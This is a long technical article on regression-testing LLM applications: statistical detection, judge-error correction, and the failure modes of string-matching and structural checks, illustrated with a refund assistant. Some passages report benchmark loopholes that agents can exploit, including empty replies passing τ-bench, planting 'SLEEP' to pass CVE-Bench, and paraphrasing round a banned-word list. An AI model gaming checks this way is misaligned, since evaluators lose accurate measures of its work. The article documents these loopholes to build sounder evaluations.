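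On random requests to the refund assistant, the average shift is 2% × 40%, or 0.008, if the deletion affects nothing else. With 20 random requests, the bound is 0.16. A perfect check for wrongful refunds detects the loss in 15% of such suites, so a more sophisticated judge could add almost nothing. With 200 random requests, the bound is 1.6, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 1. If all the requests are made on day 10, the shift is 0, and no judge can detect the loss however many requests there are.

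In practice, prompt edits tend to change the wording of unrelated answers too, so the shift on day-10 requests would probably be slightly above zero. A sensitive enough test could then detect that something had changed, but it wouldn't show that late customers were getting refunds. The bound concerns telling two versions apart, which is easier than recognising that a rule has been lost.

Conversely, Su and colleagues also proved that for any shift ε above zero, some test can detect it with a number of samples that grows as 1/ε². For a shift of 0.008 and a 5% chance of error, the constants in their proof give about 115,000 samples. A perfect check for wrongful refunds needs only about 375, because the old assistant never offered one, so a single example is enough to show a change. The larger number covers the harder case in which both versions produce the telltale output but at different rates.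 The theorem guarantees that a telltale output exists, but the tester still has to know which output to check for.

The theorem assumes that inputs arrive at random. If a fault appears on only a share ρ of inputs, random sampling takes 1/ρ inputs on average to find one that triggers it, or 50 for the shop's rule. A tester who knows the rule can write such an input immediately.

The bound doesn't apply to checks that don't rely on outputs. Su and colleagues compare a hash of each component (a short code computed from its contents) with the hash on record. This reveals a changed prompt without running the model, but it can't distinguish a deleted rule from a corrected typo. The shop's engineer already knows that the prompt has changed, so the method would be more useful for detecting a policy document that someone replaced without telling anyone.

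### Repeated runs

An assistant that has lost the fifth rule may refuse the day-45 customer on one run and offer a refund on the next, so running each case several times gives the fault more chances to appear. The benefit depends on what produces the 40% figure.

Suppose the suite has four relevant cases and a perfect check. If the assistant breaks the rule on 40% of runs of every case, running each case five times detects the fault as well as running 20 cases once each, and the chance of missing the fault falls from 13% to 0.004%. If the assistant instead breaks the rule on every run of 40% of relevant cases and never on the others, the chance stays at 13% however many times each case is run.

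There is some evidence that many regressions are consistent. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) studied how five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 classified online comments as toxic or harmless. They ran each input 20 times with random sampling to see how much the model's answers varied. Of the inputs that went from right to wrong when one model replaced another, 63.8% got the same label every time. The models are old and the task is simple, but the result is a reason to spend at least part of a testing budget on different cases rather than repeated runs of the same ones.

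Running each case repeatedly also produces a pass rate, which is a better basis for a decision than a single pass or fail. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a testing tool that runs a scenario many times and calculates a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true pass rates that fit the results. The tool returns a pass if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

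Suppose the requirement is 85% and the application passes 90% of its runs. The lower end of the interval is 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both verdicts are inconclusive. After 200 runs it is just above 85%, and the scenario passes. An ordinary test suite would return a pass or a fail after a single run, and it would return a fail one time in ten.

Bhardwaj's formula requires 215 runs of each version for a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Testing each of 50 scenarios this way takes more than 10,000 runs of every new release.

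One remedy is to stop testing as soon as the evidence is clear. The tool uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a method from the 1940s that keeps a running score. To distinguish a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, each pass moves the score 0.12 towards "no regression" and each failure moves it 0.69 towards "regression". Each step is the logarithm of how many times more likely that result is under one pass rate than under the other. Testing ends when the score reaches 2.25 towards "no regression" or 2.89 towards "regression". If the true rate is 90%, this takes a little over 50 runs on average, about half as many as a test of fixed size.

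In Bhardwaj's experiments with four models and three kinds of agent, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs, while the fixed test used 100. This reduction is close to the largest the method can achieve, because every run passed and, with the settings above, 20 passes in a row are enough to end the test. An application that sometimes fails would need more runs.

The tool also uses more of what each run produces. It converts the record of a run into a list of numbers, called a fingerprint, that describes features such as the tools used, the length of the output and the structure of the steps. A statistical test then compares the two versions' average fingerprints. The reported power (the share of changes detected) was 86% with fingerprints and 0% with pass rates.

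This comparison is limited because the pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, so there was no loss of quality for a pass-rate test to find. The fingerprints detected changes in behaviour, some or all of which may have been harmless. A prompt edit that makes replies shorter would also change the fingerprint. Bhardwaj says that experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation. Until they are done, a changed fingerprint is best treated as a reason to read some outputs.

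*AgentAssay* also reports a 100% saving from analysing records of earlier runs instead of running the agent again. Records of the old version can show which tools and paths the tests exercised, but not how a new version behaves. Bhardwaj accepts that testing a new version still requires live runs.

These calculations assume that runs are independent and that the application doesn't change during the test. A provider that caches answers to identical requests would make the application look more consistent than it is, and one that updates the model partway through would mix results from two versions.

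### Comparing the same cases before and after

A tester who runs the same suite on both versions can compare them case by case. Suppose that the shop's 200 cases come out like this:

| | Passes after the change | Fails after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed before** | 181 | 9 |
| **Failed before** | 2 | 8 |

The pass rate has fallen from 95% to 91.5%. Quinn McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the 11 cases whose result changed, because the 189 with the same result both times provide no evidence about which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 11 would be as likely to change from fail to pass as from pass to fail.

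The chance of nine or more heads in 11 tosses is (55 + 11 + 1)/2,048, or 3.3%. Doubling that to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.065. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the drop might be chance. A tester who cares only about losses can use the one-sided figure of 0.033, which is below the threshold, but must decide to do so before seeing the results.

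Pairing the cases makes the test more sensitive. If the tester treated the two pass rates as coming from unrelated sets of cases, the *p*-value would be about 0.16. The lopsidedness of the changes matters more than the size of the suite. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has an example with only 20 cases, where a new method fixes eight and breaks one. The two-sided *p*-value for that split is 0.04.

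In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon applied the one-sided version to language models. They wanted to know whether techniques that make a model cheaper to run, often by storing its numbers at lower precision, also make it less accurate. They compared 17 altered set-ups with the originals, mostly on a set of about 25,000 benchmark questions.

Four of the set-ups should have made no difference: a plain rerun, different serving software, a different number of processors and different hardware. Even so, 1.3% to 2.8% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The changes went both ways in nearly equal numbers, and the test correctly reported no loss. At the same rates, a suite of 200 questions would have three to six changed results after a release that changed nothing.

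Counting changed results is a poor way to detect a loss of accuracy. Two low-precision versions of the same small Llama model each changed the result on about 9% of questions. One was as accurate as the original, but the other lost 0.8 points because its changes were mostly for the worse (*p* of about 0.00002).

Kübler and colleagues say their method can confidently detect a drop of 0.3%, but the result behind this claim is weaker than the claim suggests. A larger Llama model lost 0.29 points over about 20,000 questions, and three ways of combining the benchmarks gave *p*-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. The researchers count a loss if any of the three is below 0.05, and they made 17 comparisons, so one result of this strength could easily be chance. The evidence for the 0.8-point loss is much stronger.

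A suite of 200 is far less sensitive than this. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that comparisons of this kind between models are routinely too small, and recommends stating in advance how large an effect the test could detect. In the shop's suite, if four cases change and all get worse, the one-sided *p*-value is 0.0625, so the test needs at least five. It therefore can't confirm a loss smaller than 2.5 points, which is five of the 200 cases.

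Losing the fifth rule causes an average of 1.6 new failures in a random suite of 200 cases. There is an 80% chance of at least one new failure, but only about a 2% chance of five or more. A tester who waits for a significant fall in the overall pass rate would therefore discard nearly all of this evidence. For a firm rule such as a refund limit, it makes more sense to read every new failure, since one wrongful refund shows that the assistant can break the rule. McNemar's test is better suited to qualities that an application is expected to get wrong sometimes.

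The test can also account for repeated runs, which give each case a pass rate before and after the change instead of a single pass or fail. Kübler and colleagues handle scores like these with a permutation test. In its usual paired form, a program randomly swaps the "before" and "after" labels within each case, thousands of times, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one.

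They also suggest saving money by removing cases whose results are unlikely to change. In one experiment, they ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and found that almost half gave the same result every time. After they dropped these, the remaining questions still included 86% to 89% of those whose results changed when they later switched to a low-precision version of the model.

This procedure would be a bad idea for the shop. Lower precision acts like a small random disturbance, which mainly affects questions the model was already unsure about, but deleting a rule can also change answers the model gave consistently. A day-45 customer might get a correct refusal ten times out of ten while the rule is in the prompt, so the procedure would remove the case that detects the rule's deletion. The toxicity study is consistent with this, since most of its regressions fell on inputs with settled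 answers.

### Testing by slices

Gains elsewhere can keep the overall pass rate from falling when one group of cases gets worse. Suppose that 20 of the shop's 200 cases fall between day 31 and day 60. After an update, eight of these go from pass to fail and none go from fail to pass, while ten of the other 180 go from fail to pass. The overall pass rate rises by one point, but McNemar's test on the group of 20 gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.008.

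Ma, Yang and Kästner argued for testing language models this way. They studied ten possible replacements of one model by another, each with four prompts and two sets of comments. In 87.9% of the replacements that raised overall accuracy, at least one right answer became wrong. Across all replacements, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong, so a test that failed whenever a single answer got worse would have failed almost every time.

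The losses were also concentrated in toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of a set from GitHub but accounted for 90% of the regressions. A moderation tool that lost accuracy in this way would miss more abuse, which matters more to its owner than a small change in average accuracy.

Ma, Yang and Kästner concluded that a regression test should apply to a slice (a group of related cases) and fail when the slice's pass rate falls by more than a set amount. The percentages come from models that are now obsolete, but the argument doesn't depend on them, because any model's average pass rate can rise while its pass rate on one slice falls.

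Slices need labels, and their study relied on labels that other researchers had already attached to the discussions. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, tried to find slices automatically. Their test case was a coding agent that attempts to fix 500 real software faults. The method has two stages:

1. The program runs the old version on every case and extracts measurements from its logs, such as how the agent moved between reading, editing and testing code. A search procedure modelled on evolution then groups the cases into slices of 5 to 19. It favours groups whose members have similar measurements and either nearly all pass or nearly all fail.
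2. After a change, the program runs the new version on one to four cases from each slice. It uses the results and the shift in the measurements to rank the slices by how likely they are to have got worse, so that testers can run the most suspicious ones in full.

They tried it on four changes, two of the model and two of the prompt. In three of the four, the agent fixed more faults overall while a number of slices got worse:

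| Change | Faults fixed, before and after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Model from another family | 56.4% → 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Stronger model from the same family | 71.4% → 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions on submitting work | 56.4% → 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for issuing commands | 37.8% → 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Muse and colleagues count a slice as worse if it has even one more failure than before, so some slices will look worse by chance. The way they form the slices makes this more likely, because a slice in which every case passed on the old version can't improve, and random variation can only make it look worse. If 2% of passing cases fail when the unchanged agent is rerun, 18% of ten-case slices that had passed completely will appear to have regressed. Such a rerun would show how many of the slices in the table got worse by chance.

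In the average slice, more than 97% of the cases had the same result on the old version, compared with 74% to 84% for two standard clustering methods. The procedure searches for this property, so the figure shows little more than that the search works. For all four changes, the ranking placed regressed slices earlier than a random order did, but a random order is a weak baseline.

Tests chosen from slices based on the old version's behaviour can also miss a lost rule. The old refund assistant refuses both a customer on day 45 and one on day 70 because they are past the limit. An automatic method would probably put them in the same slice, and might then choose the day-70 customer to represent it. But only the day-45 customer's answer changes when the fifth rule disappears. The shop would do better to define a slice for each rule, using the cases where that rule decides the answer.

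Testing more slices produces more false alarms. With 20 independent slices and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 64%. Bhardwaj recommends the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest *p*-value with 5% divided by the number of slices, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a *p*-value exceeds its threshold. With one slice for each of the shop's five rules, the smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.01, so the 0.008 in the example above would still be significant.

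### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge that makes mistakes distorts the pass rate even when the suite is large and the cases are well chosen. Suppose that a judge passes 95% of good answers and fails 40% of bad ones, and that the share of answers that follow the rules falls from 98% to 88%. Before the change, the judge passes

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 94.3%

of the answers. Afterwards it passes

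0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.60 = 90.8%.

A loss of ten points appears as a loss of 3.5 points. On a suite of 200 tests, this is the same drop as in the McNemar example, which did not meet the two-sided standard for significance.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let *a* be the share of good answers that the judge passes and *b* the share of bad answers that it fails. If the true share of good answers is *c*, the judge's pass rate is *ca* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*). Solving for *c* gives

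*c* = (pass rate + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

For the second release this is (0.908 + 0.40 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.40 − 1), or 0.308/0.35, which recovers the true figure of 88%.

The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often, in which case the formula divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction, explicitly excludes the case *J* = 0, and requires the answers used to measure the judge to be independent of those in the test.

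To estimate *a* and *b*, people have to label a calibration set, a sample of answers that the judge also grades. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the test set and the calibration set. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones, their intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw pass rate almost never did, except at the few true values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

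The correction removes the distortion but increases the uncertainty. With 200 test answers, the raw pass rate of 90.8% has a margin of error of about 4 points. Dividing by 0.35 increases the margin to about 11 points. If the shop estimated the judge's error rates from 100 good and 100 bad answers, the margin grows to about 16 points, so the corrected estimate for the second release is 88%, give or take 16 points. Lee and colleagues show how to reduce the margin by labelling more of whichever kind of answer contributes most to it, but the gain is limited when the judge is this weak.

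The shop could instead ask people to grade 200 of the new release's answers directly, which would give a margin of about 4.5 points for the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues made this comparison for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between pairs of answers. None of the judges gave a more precise estimate than direct grading with the same labels, although one did on an easier benchmark. The main advantage of a calibration set is that the shop can reuse it for later releases.

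### When the judge's errors change with the release

Reusing the calibration set is valid only if *a* and *b* stay the same, meaning that the judge still passes the same proportion of good answers and fails the same proportion of bad ones. The share of good answers can change, as it does in a regression. Lee and colleagues justify assuming that *a* and *b* are constant on the grounds that testers use the same judge and grading prompt each time.

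That isn't enough if the application starts making a different kind of mistake. Before the fifth rule disappeared, the assistant's few bad answers might have been muddled replies that a judge could recognise. Afterwards, many are clear and polite statements that the limit is 60 days. Suppose that the judge now fails only 10% of bad answers instead of 40%. With true compliance at 88%, its pass rate is

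0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.90 = 94.4%,

slightly higher than before the change. The correction, still using the old error rates, gives 98.3%. A ten-point loss has become a small improvement, and a larger suite would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

The corrected score can also show a loss when compliance hasn't changed. If a new prompt makes the assistant's good answers longer, and the judge passes 90% of them instead of 95%, a release with compliance still at 98% gets a corrected score of 84%. Because *J* is 0.35, the five-point drop in the judge's pass rate for good answers produces an apparent loss of 14 points.

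Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case like this in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from a standard benchmark, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. One of the judges was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a *J* of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, the estimated gap grew to 33 points, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49.

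Correcting each model's score with error rates specific to that model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A method that did better starts from the human grades on a sample of each model's answers, then adjusts them by the difference between the judge's pass rates on the full test and on that sample. The adjustment gets less weight when the judge is poor. This method put Gemma ahead by 15 points, about three times the true gap.

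Two releases of one application are usually more alike than two models from different companies, so errors this large may be uncommon in regression testing. But Fiedler also found a problem in a milder case, on mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's *J* did not differ clearly between them. The shared correction still gave a confident difference of 9 points with one judge and 6 with the other.

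Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model and drawing a weaker conclusion if *J* is low or differs between models. The shop therefore needs people to label some answers from every new release, including bad ones, which are easiest to find among the cases written for each rule.

A change in the judge's errors also makes the other calculations unreliable. The *s* in the detection formula is the share of violations that the check catches, and a value measured on old violations may be far too high for new ones. McNemar's test counts a change in the judge's verdict as a change in the answer, so if the provider has updated the judge between releases, the result may reflect only the update. The shop can prevent this by keeping the old release's answers and having the current judge grade both sets together. This does not help when the judge is unchanged but is worse at recognising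 the new release's mistakes.

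## Experiments on string-matching assertions

An assertion's mistakes follow from a few lines of code, so a tester can often predict them. For the customer who asks for a refund on day 45, the shop's simplest check would search the reply for "30 days", on the assumption that an assistant that states the right limit also applies it. Here are five ways for this check, and others like it, to go wrong:

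| Check | Text it examines | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Must contain "30 days" | "Your refund is approved and will arrive within 30 days." | False pass: the phrase appears without the behaviour |
| Must contain "30 days" | "We no longer hold you to 30 days, so your refund is approved." | False pass: the reply negates the phrase |
| Must contain "30 days" | "Sorry, we stop taking returns a month after purchase." | False alarm: the behaviour appears in other words |
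| Must not contain "refund is approved" | An empty reply | False pass: there is nothing to find |
| Judge's verdict must contain "COMPLIANT" | "NONCOMPLIANT" | False pass: the check misreads the verdict |

### The words without the behaviour

Without the fifth rule, the prompt contains two policies and no instruction for choosing between them. The model might well reply, "One policy allows 30 days and another allows 60, so you qualify." This reply contains "30 days" and passes the check, so the check is weak against the kind of reply this regression is likely to produce.

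Benchmarks for agents have the same weakness. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten popular ones and found that in seven the recorded result could differ from what the agent had achieved. They also repaired CVE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can exploit known security flaws in websites. In one type of attack, the attacker uses the command SLEEP to make the database pause if a condition is true, then infers the answer from the delay. CVE-Bench counted the attack as a success if SLEEP appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This check inflated the success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

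MedAgentBench, which tests agents on medical records, has a similar fault. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an agent that submits a change to a record receives the reply "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no code makes the change, and the grader scores the message instead of the record. The shop would make the same mistake if it tested its fourth rule by searching for "I've passed this to a colleague". The assistant can write that sentence whether or not the conversation reaches a member of staff, so the test should check the staff queue for the conversation.

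Negation is hard to handle with patterns. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark designers to allow for words such as "not", but a check that rejected every reply containing "not" would reject the correct answer "We do not give refunds after 30 days".

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, measured how much negation affects string matching. They asked two small models trivia questions, challenged the answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?", and recorded whether the models gave up answers that had been right. If the right answer was Mars, a search for it in the second reply would pass "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", although the model has abandoned it. They therefore had a Claude model judge which answer each reply settled on. The judge changed 134 of 772 labels for the Qwen model and 170 of 792 for the Llama model, which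 raised the measured rate of giving in by about 18 and 24 points, respectively. They checked doubtful verdicts by hand but did not compare the judge with a full set of human labels, so these increases are approximate.

The string check failed most on the replies the experiment was about, because a model that changes its answer often includes the old one in its reply. Similarly, a refund assistant that makes an exception to a limit is likely to mention the limit.

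### The behaviour in other words

A check for a required phrase also rejects good answers that use different wording. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark of 165 tasks on test websites, including a shop and a discussion forum. Its evaluator combines string matching with checks such as whether the site ended up in the right state. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT 5.5 in four set-ups and reviewed every run the evaluator had marked as failed. In 47 of these runs, the agent had completed the task. Common causes were correct answers in the wrong format and successful changes to the site that the evaluator did not detect. Depending on the set-up, these errors lowered the score by 9 to 14 tasks, or 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

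The evaluator's error distorted the regression test because it did not affect both versions equally. When Gan and colleagues gave one version of the agent 25 actions per task instead of 15, its automatic score fell from 49 tasks to 43. The human reviewers' count fell only from 58 to 57, so almost all of the apparent regression came from the evaluator.

Gan and colleagues reviewed only the failures, so their corrected scores still include any tasks wrongly marked as passed. Zhu and colleagues found some of these false passes on the full WebArena benchmark, where loose matching and an unvalidated judge inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. An evaluator can therefore be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others, and neither error is visible in the total score.

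Testers can add alternatives to a pattern, but each one lets more wrong replies pass. If the shop's check also accepts "a month", it will pass "Your refund should arrive in a month." When a check forbids a phrase, paraphrases cause false passes instead of false alarms. For example, a check that forbids "60 days" will pass a reply that offers "two months".

### The 2023 dispute about ChatGPT

A format-sensitive check once persuaded many people that a model had lost an ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. In one test, they asked for code and counted a reply as a success only if it ran exactly as written. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% to 10% between the two versions.

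The June version had begun to put its code between marks that tell a chat window to display it as code. These marks are not part of the programming language, so the replies no longer ran, even if the code inside them was correct. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied that the test had detected a change of style and that the study had not checked whether the code was correct. The test accurately measured a regression for any application that ran the replies directly, but it did not measure the model's ability to program.

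Narayanan and Kapoor had a different objection to a test that asked whether numbers were prime. The study originally used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", whatever the number. The apparent collapse in mathematical ability was mostly a change in which answer the model guessed.

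### Empty answers

The right answer in all 20 of the shop's cases between day 31 and day 60 is a refusal, so they have the same weakness as a prime-identification test that contains only primes. If the only check is that no refund goes out, an assistant that refuses everybody scores 100%, and so does one that crashes and returns nothing.

τ-bench is a benchmark for customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The benchmark counts these tasks as passed if the agent leaves the booking database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that returns only empty replies passes them all and scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

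An agent can pass by including too much in its reply, just as it can by including nothing. On another 2% of the airline tasks, τ-bench searches the reply for text from the database, so an agent that prints the entire database passes.

Replacing the string check with a judge doesn't necessarily help. WebArena's judge for tasks whose right answer is "N/A" accepts an empty reply. A better remedy is to pair each prohibition with a requirement. The shop could require the reply to give a reason for the refusal, and add test cases with customers on day 25 who are due a refund.

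### A fault in the check itself

Aamir and Bin Adil's judge returned one of four verdicts: CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. Their program first checked whether each verdict contained "CORRECT". Since "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT.

The first run produced 190 CORRECT verdicts, 10 RETRACTED and none of the other two. It also scored the small Qwen model's initial answers as 100% accurate, although the model got only 46.6% of the questions right when the researchers screened the full pool. They had read conversations in which the model settled on a wrong answer, so they knew that a count of zero was impossible. They changed the program to match whole words and to test for "INCORRECT" first. Because they had saved the conversations, they only had to regrade them, which took minutes, whereas regenerating them would have taken hours.

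Aamir and Bin Adil recommend looking for impossible values before trusting any labels. This catches large faults, but a parser that misread one verdict in ten would still produce a believable score. It also works less well on an application that really passes nearly every test, because 200 passes out of 200 would not look suspicious. The shop can protect itself better by sending a known bad reply through the whole procedure before each run, and stopping if the reply passes.

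A check can also stop working when something it depends on changes. OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, used the internal names of page elements on public websites to decide whether an agent had succeeded. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, which lowered one leading agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points.

### Checking structure instead of wording

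Ordinary code is much more reliable when a requirement concerns structure, such as which fields a message has, who wrote it and the order of events. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) measured this in the most detail in *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs*.

Model providers accept conversations in different formats. Translation libraries such as LiteLLM convert between them, so a developer can switch providers without rewriting the application. A converted request can be valid but lack part of the original. In one experiment, a translator silently deleted a mid-conversation instruction that disabled a tool. A Gemini model that had refused to use the tool in 11 of 11 conversations then refused in none. Google's conversion service kept only the last of two system messages. If the shop had split its rules between two messages, it could lose the rules in the first by switching providers,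 with no edit to the prompt.

General tests may not reveal such a loss. The converted requests caused no detectable drop in a Gemini model's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems.

Liu and colleagues wrote a checker that uses only ordinary code:

1. It converts the original request and the translated one into a common form: an ordered list of events, each with a speaker, a type of content and any flags, plus the settings that the developer chose.
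2. It ignores differences that don't change the information, such as a provider's different name for the same role.
3. It applies fixed rules to whatever differences remain. These detect, for example, a missing message, a tool result that no longer matches its request, or the loss of a flag showing that a tool had failed.

They tested it on faults that they had planted, on harmless changes that it should accept, and on bugs that people had reported in public:

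| Test material | Faults caught | Harmless changes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with one planted fault each | 1,595 of 2,129 (74.9%) | 0 of 335 |
| Examples written after the rules were final | 95 of 125 (76.0%) | 2 of 100 |
| The same, with later examples added | 160 of 220 (72.7%) | 5 of 170 |
| Public bugs that the researchers could reproduce | 45 of 57 (78.9%) | – |

The rules missed about a quarter of the planted faults, and some others triggered a different rule from the one meant for them. The public bugs are better evidence than the planted ones because the researchers didn't invent them. Of the 57 public bugs, 14 came from reports opened in the 50 hours after the rules became final, and the checker caught 10 of these. The figures still overstate how many translation bugs the checker would catch in practice, because 23 of the 125 public reports that Liu and colleagues collected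 concern problems outside its scope.

They also gave the 125 faults and 100 harmless changes to judges. Some judges saw only the original request and its translation. Others also saw a reference, in this case a correct translation of the same request:

| Checker | Reference? | Faults caught (of 125) | Harmless changes flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | No | 95 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No | 72 | 6 |
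| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | 103 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 105 | 32 |
| Plain comparison by code | Yes | 124 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Yes | 108 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Yes | 120 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 122 | 25 |

Without a reference, the fixed rules and the best judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, performed about equally well. Youden's *J*, which combines missed faults and false alarms, was 0.74 for the rules and 0.70 for Gemini, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. But the rules raised far fewer false alarms, which matters when faults are rare. If one translation in 100 were faulty and the error rates stayed the same, about 28% of the rules' alarms would be real, compared with 6% of Gemini's.

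Having a reference translation mattered more than whether code or a model did the checking. Every judge caught more faults with a reference. So did a simple program that tidied up the formatting and compared the translation with the reference, and it did as well overall as the best judge, at no cost per check.

A reference is hard to get for a translation that nobody has checked, but in regression testing a team can often save the translated requests from a release it trusts and compare the next release's translations with them. Exact comparison works here, unlike on model answers, because the translators produced identical output when Liu and colleagues repeated their 4,998 tests.

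However, the saved version has to be correct. Liu and colleagues found 41 kinds of change to requests in the four best-tested translation projects, and for 26 of those kinds the projects' own tests listed the altered version as the expected output. Such a test fails if somebody corrects the alteration.

Structural checks do well because a conversation format has a limited number of fields and its documentation specifies what each one means, so the programmer can list most of the acceptable variations in advance. That is impossible for a polite refusal in English. People still have to judge some of the results, however. When they reviewed 54 distinct problems the checker reported, they confirmed 31 as defects, accepted 11 as legitimate changes and disagreed about 12.

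The shop can restate its second rule as a check on tool calls. Its test code has each customer's purchase date, so it can fail any run in which the assistant calls the refund tool more than 30 days after that date. This catches a wrongful refund however the assistant words its reply. It would miss a reply that promises a refund without calling the tool, so the shop still needs to check the text.

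### A judge that reported absent words

Using a model judge for a task that suits ordinary code can introduce errors. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) described imaginary worlds to models and asked them to work out the laws of physics. In one world, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second. The models had to state its laws while avoiding more than 20 banned words, including "energy", "friction" and "damping". Two judges, a Claude model and a GPT model, checked the responses, and a person settled their disagreements.

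The two judges disagreed on 18 verdicts. In 16 of these, the GPT judge had either reported a banned word that did not appear in the response or, more often, objected to a word that did appear but was not on the list. Zhang attributes these mistakes to the judge having gradually begun matching ideas instead of words, because a response about things shrinking is always close in meaning to "damping" or "friction". The problem was rare in two other worlds, whose lists had only 8 and 11 words. Nobody audited the verdicts on which the two judges agreed, so the overall error rate is unknown.

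Zhang suggests having code confirm that each word the judge cites appears in the response, but this catches only cited words that are missing from the response. Code could also confirm that each word is on the banned list, but then the judge is unnecessary, because a program can search the response for every banned word and its inflected forms.

Such a program enforces only the literal rule. In Zhang's experiments, one model avoided the banned word "density" by writing "heavier per equal volume", which a word search accepts. The shop should use a word search to check that its assistant never names a competitor, but it needs a judge to check that the assistant never hints that a competitor is cheaper.

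### Generating assertions from prompts

Writing checks for every rule takes time, so researchers have tried to generate them from the prompt. In *PROMPTEVALS*, Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025) collected 2,087 prompts that developers had shared through LangChain, a company that makes tools for building these applications. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o list criteria for each application's output, add any it had missed, and delete those that were wrong, redundant or hard to check. This produced 12,623 criteria, such as "The response should not list more than five highlights".

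Reviewers made fewer corrections after the extra passes. In a sample of 20 prompts, they added an average of 1.35 criteria to GPT-4o's first list and removed 1.1. In a sample of 200 final lists, they added fewer than 0.02 per prompt and removed fewer than 0.2. Vir and colleagues then trained two small open models on the final lists. On new prompts, the small models' lists scored 0.82 for similarity to the final lists, compared with 0.68 for lists GPT-4o wrote in a single pass.

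This score measures how closely one list of criteria resembles another, not whether the checks catch faults. GPT-4o wrote the lists used as the standard, and the researchers acknowledge that these may not capture everything a developer intended. The scoring program also compares criteria the way a retriever compares passages, so it would probably rate "the limit is 30 days" and "the limit is 60 days" as nearly the same. Somebody still has to turn each criterion into code or a judge's rubric, with all the risks described above.

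Vir and colleagues want it to be practical to generate checks again after every edit to a prompt. This could harm regression testing. If the shop's engineer deletes the fifth rule, a program that reads the new prompt is unlikely to generate a check for that rule, so the test would disappear along with it. The shop should keep the old criteria and have a person approve each removal.

An earlier system, *SPADE* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024), generates assertions from the history of a prompt instead. A developer who adds an instruction has often just seen the model make a mistake, so each edit suggests a check. A model writes candidate assertions, and the program selects a small set that catches most of the bad outputs in a labelled sample and rejects few of the good ones. In tests on nine applications, *SPADE* used 14% fewer assertions than simpler methods and produced 21% fewer false alarms.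 If the engineer deleted the shop's fifth rule, the edit that added it would still be in the history. But the shop would have to include some wrongful day-45 refunds in the labelled sample, or the program would have no evidence that a search for "30 days" fails to catch them.

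## Experiments on what a judge model is shown

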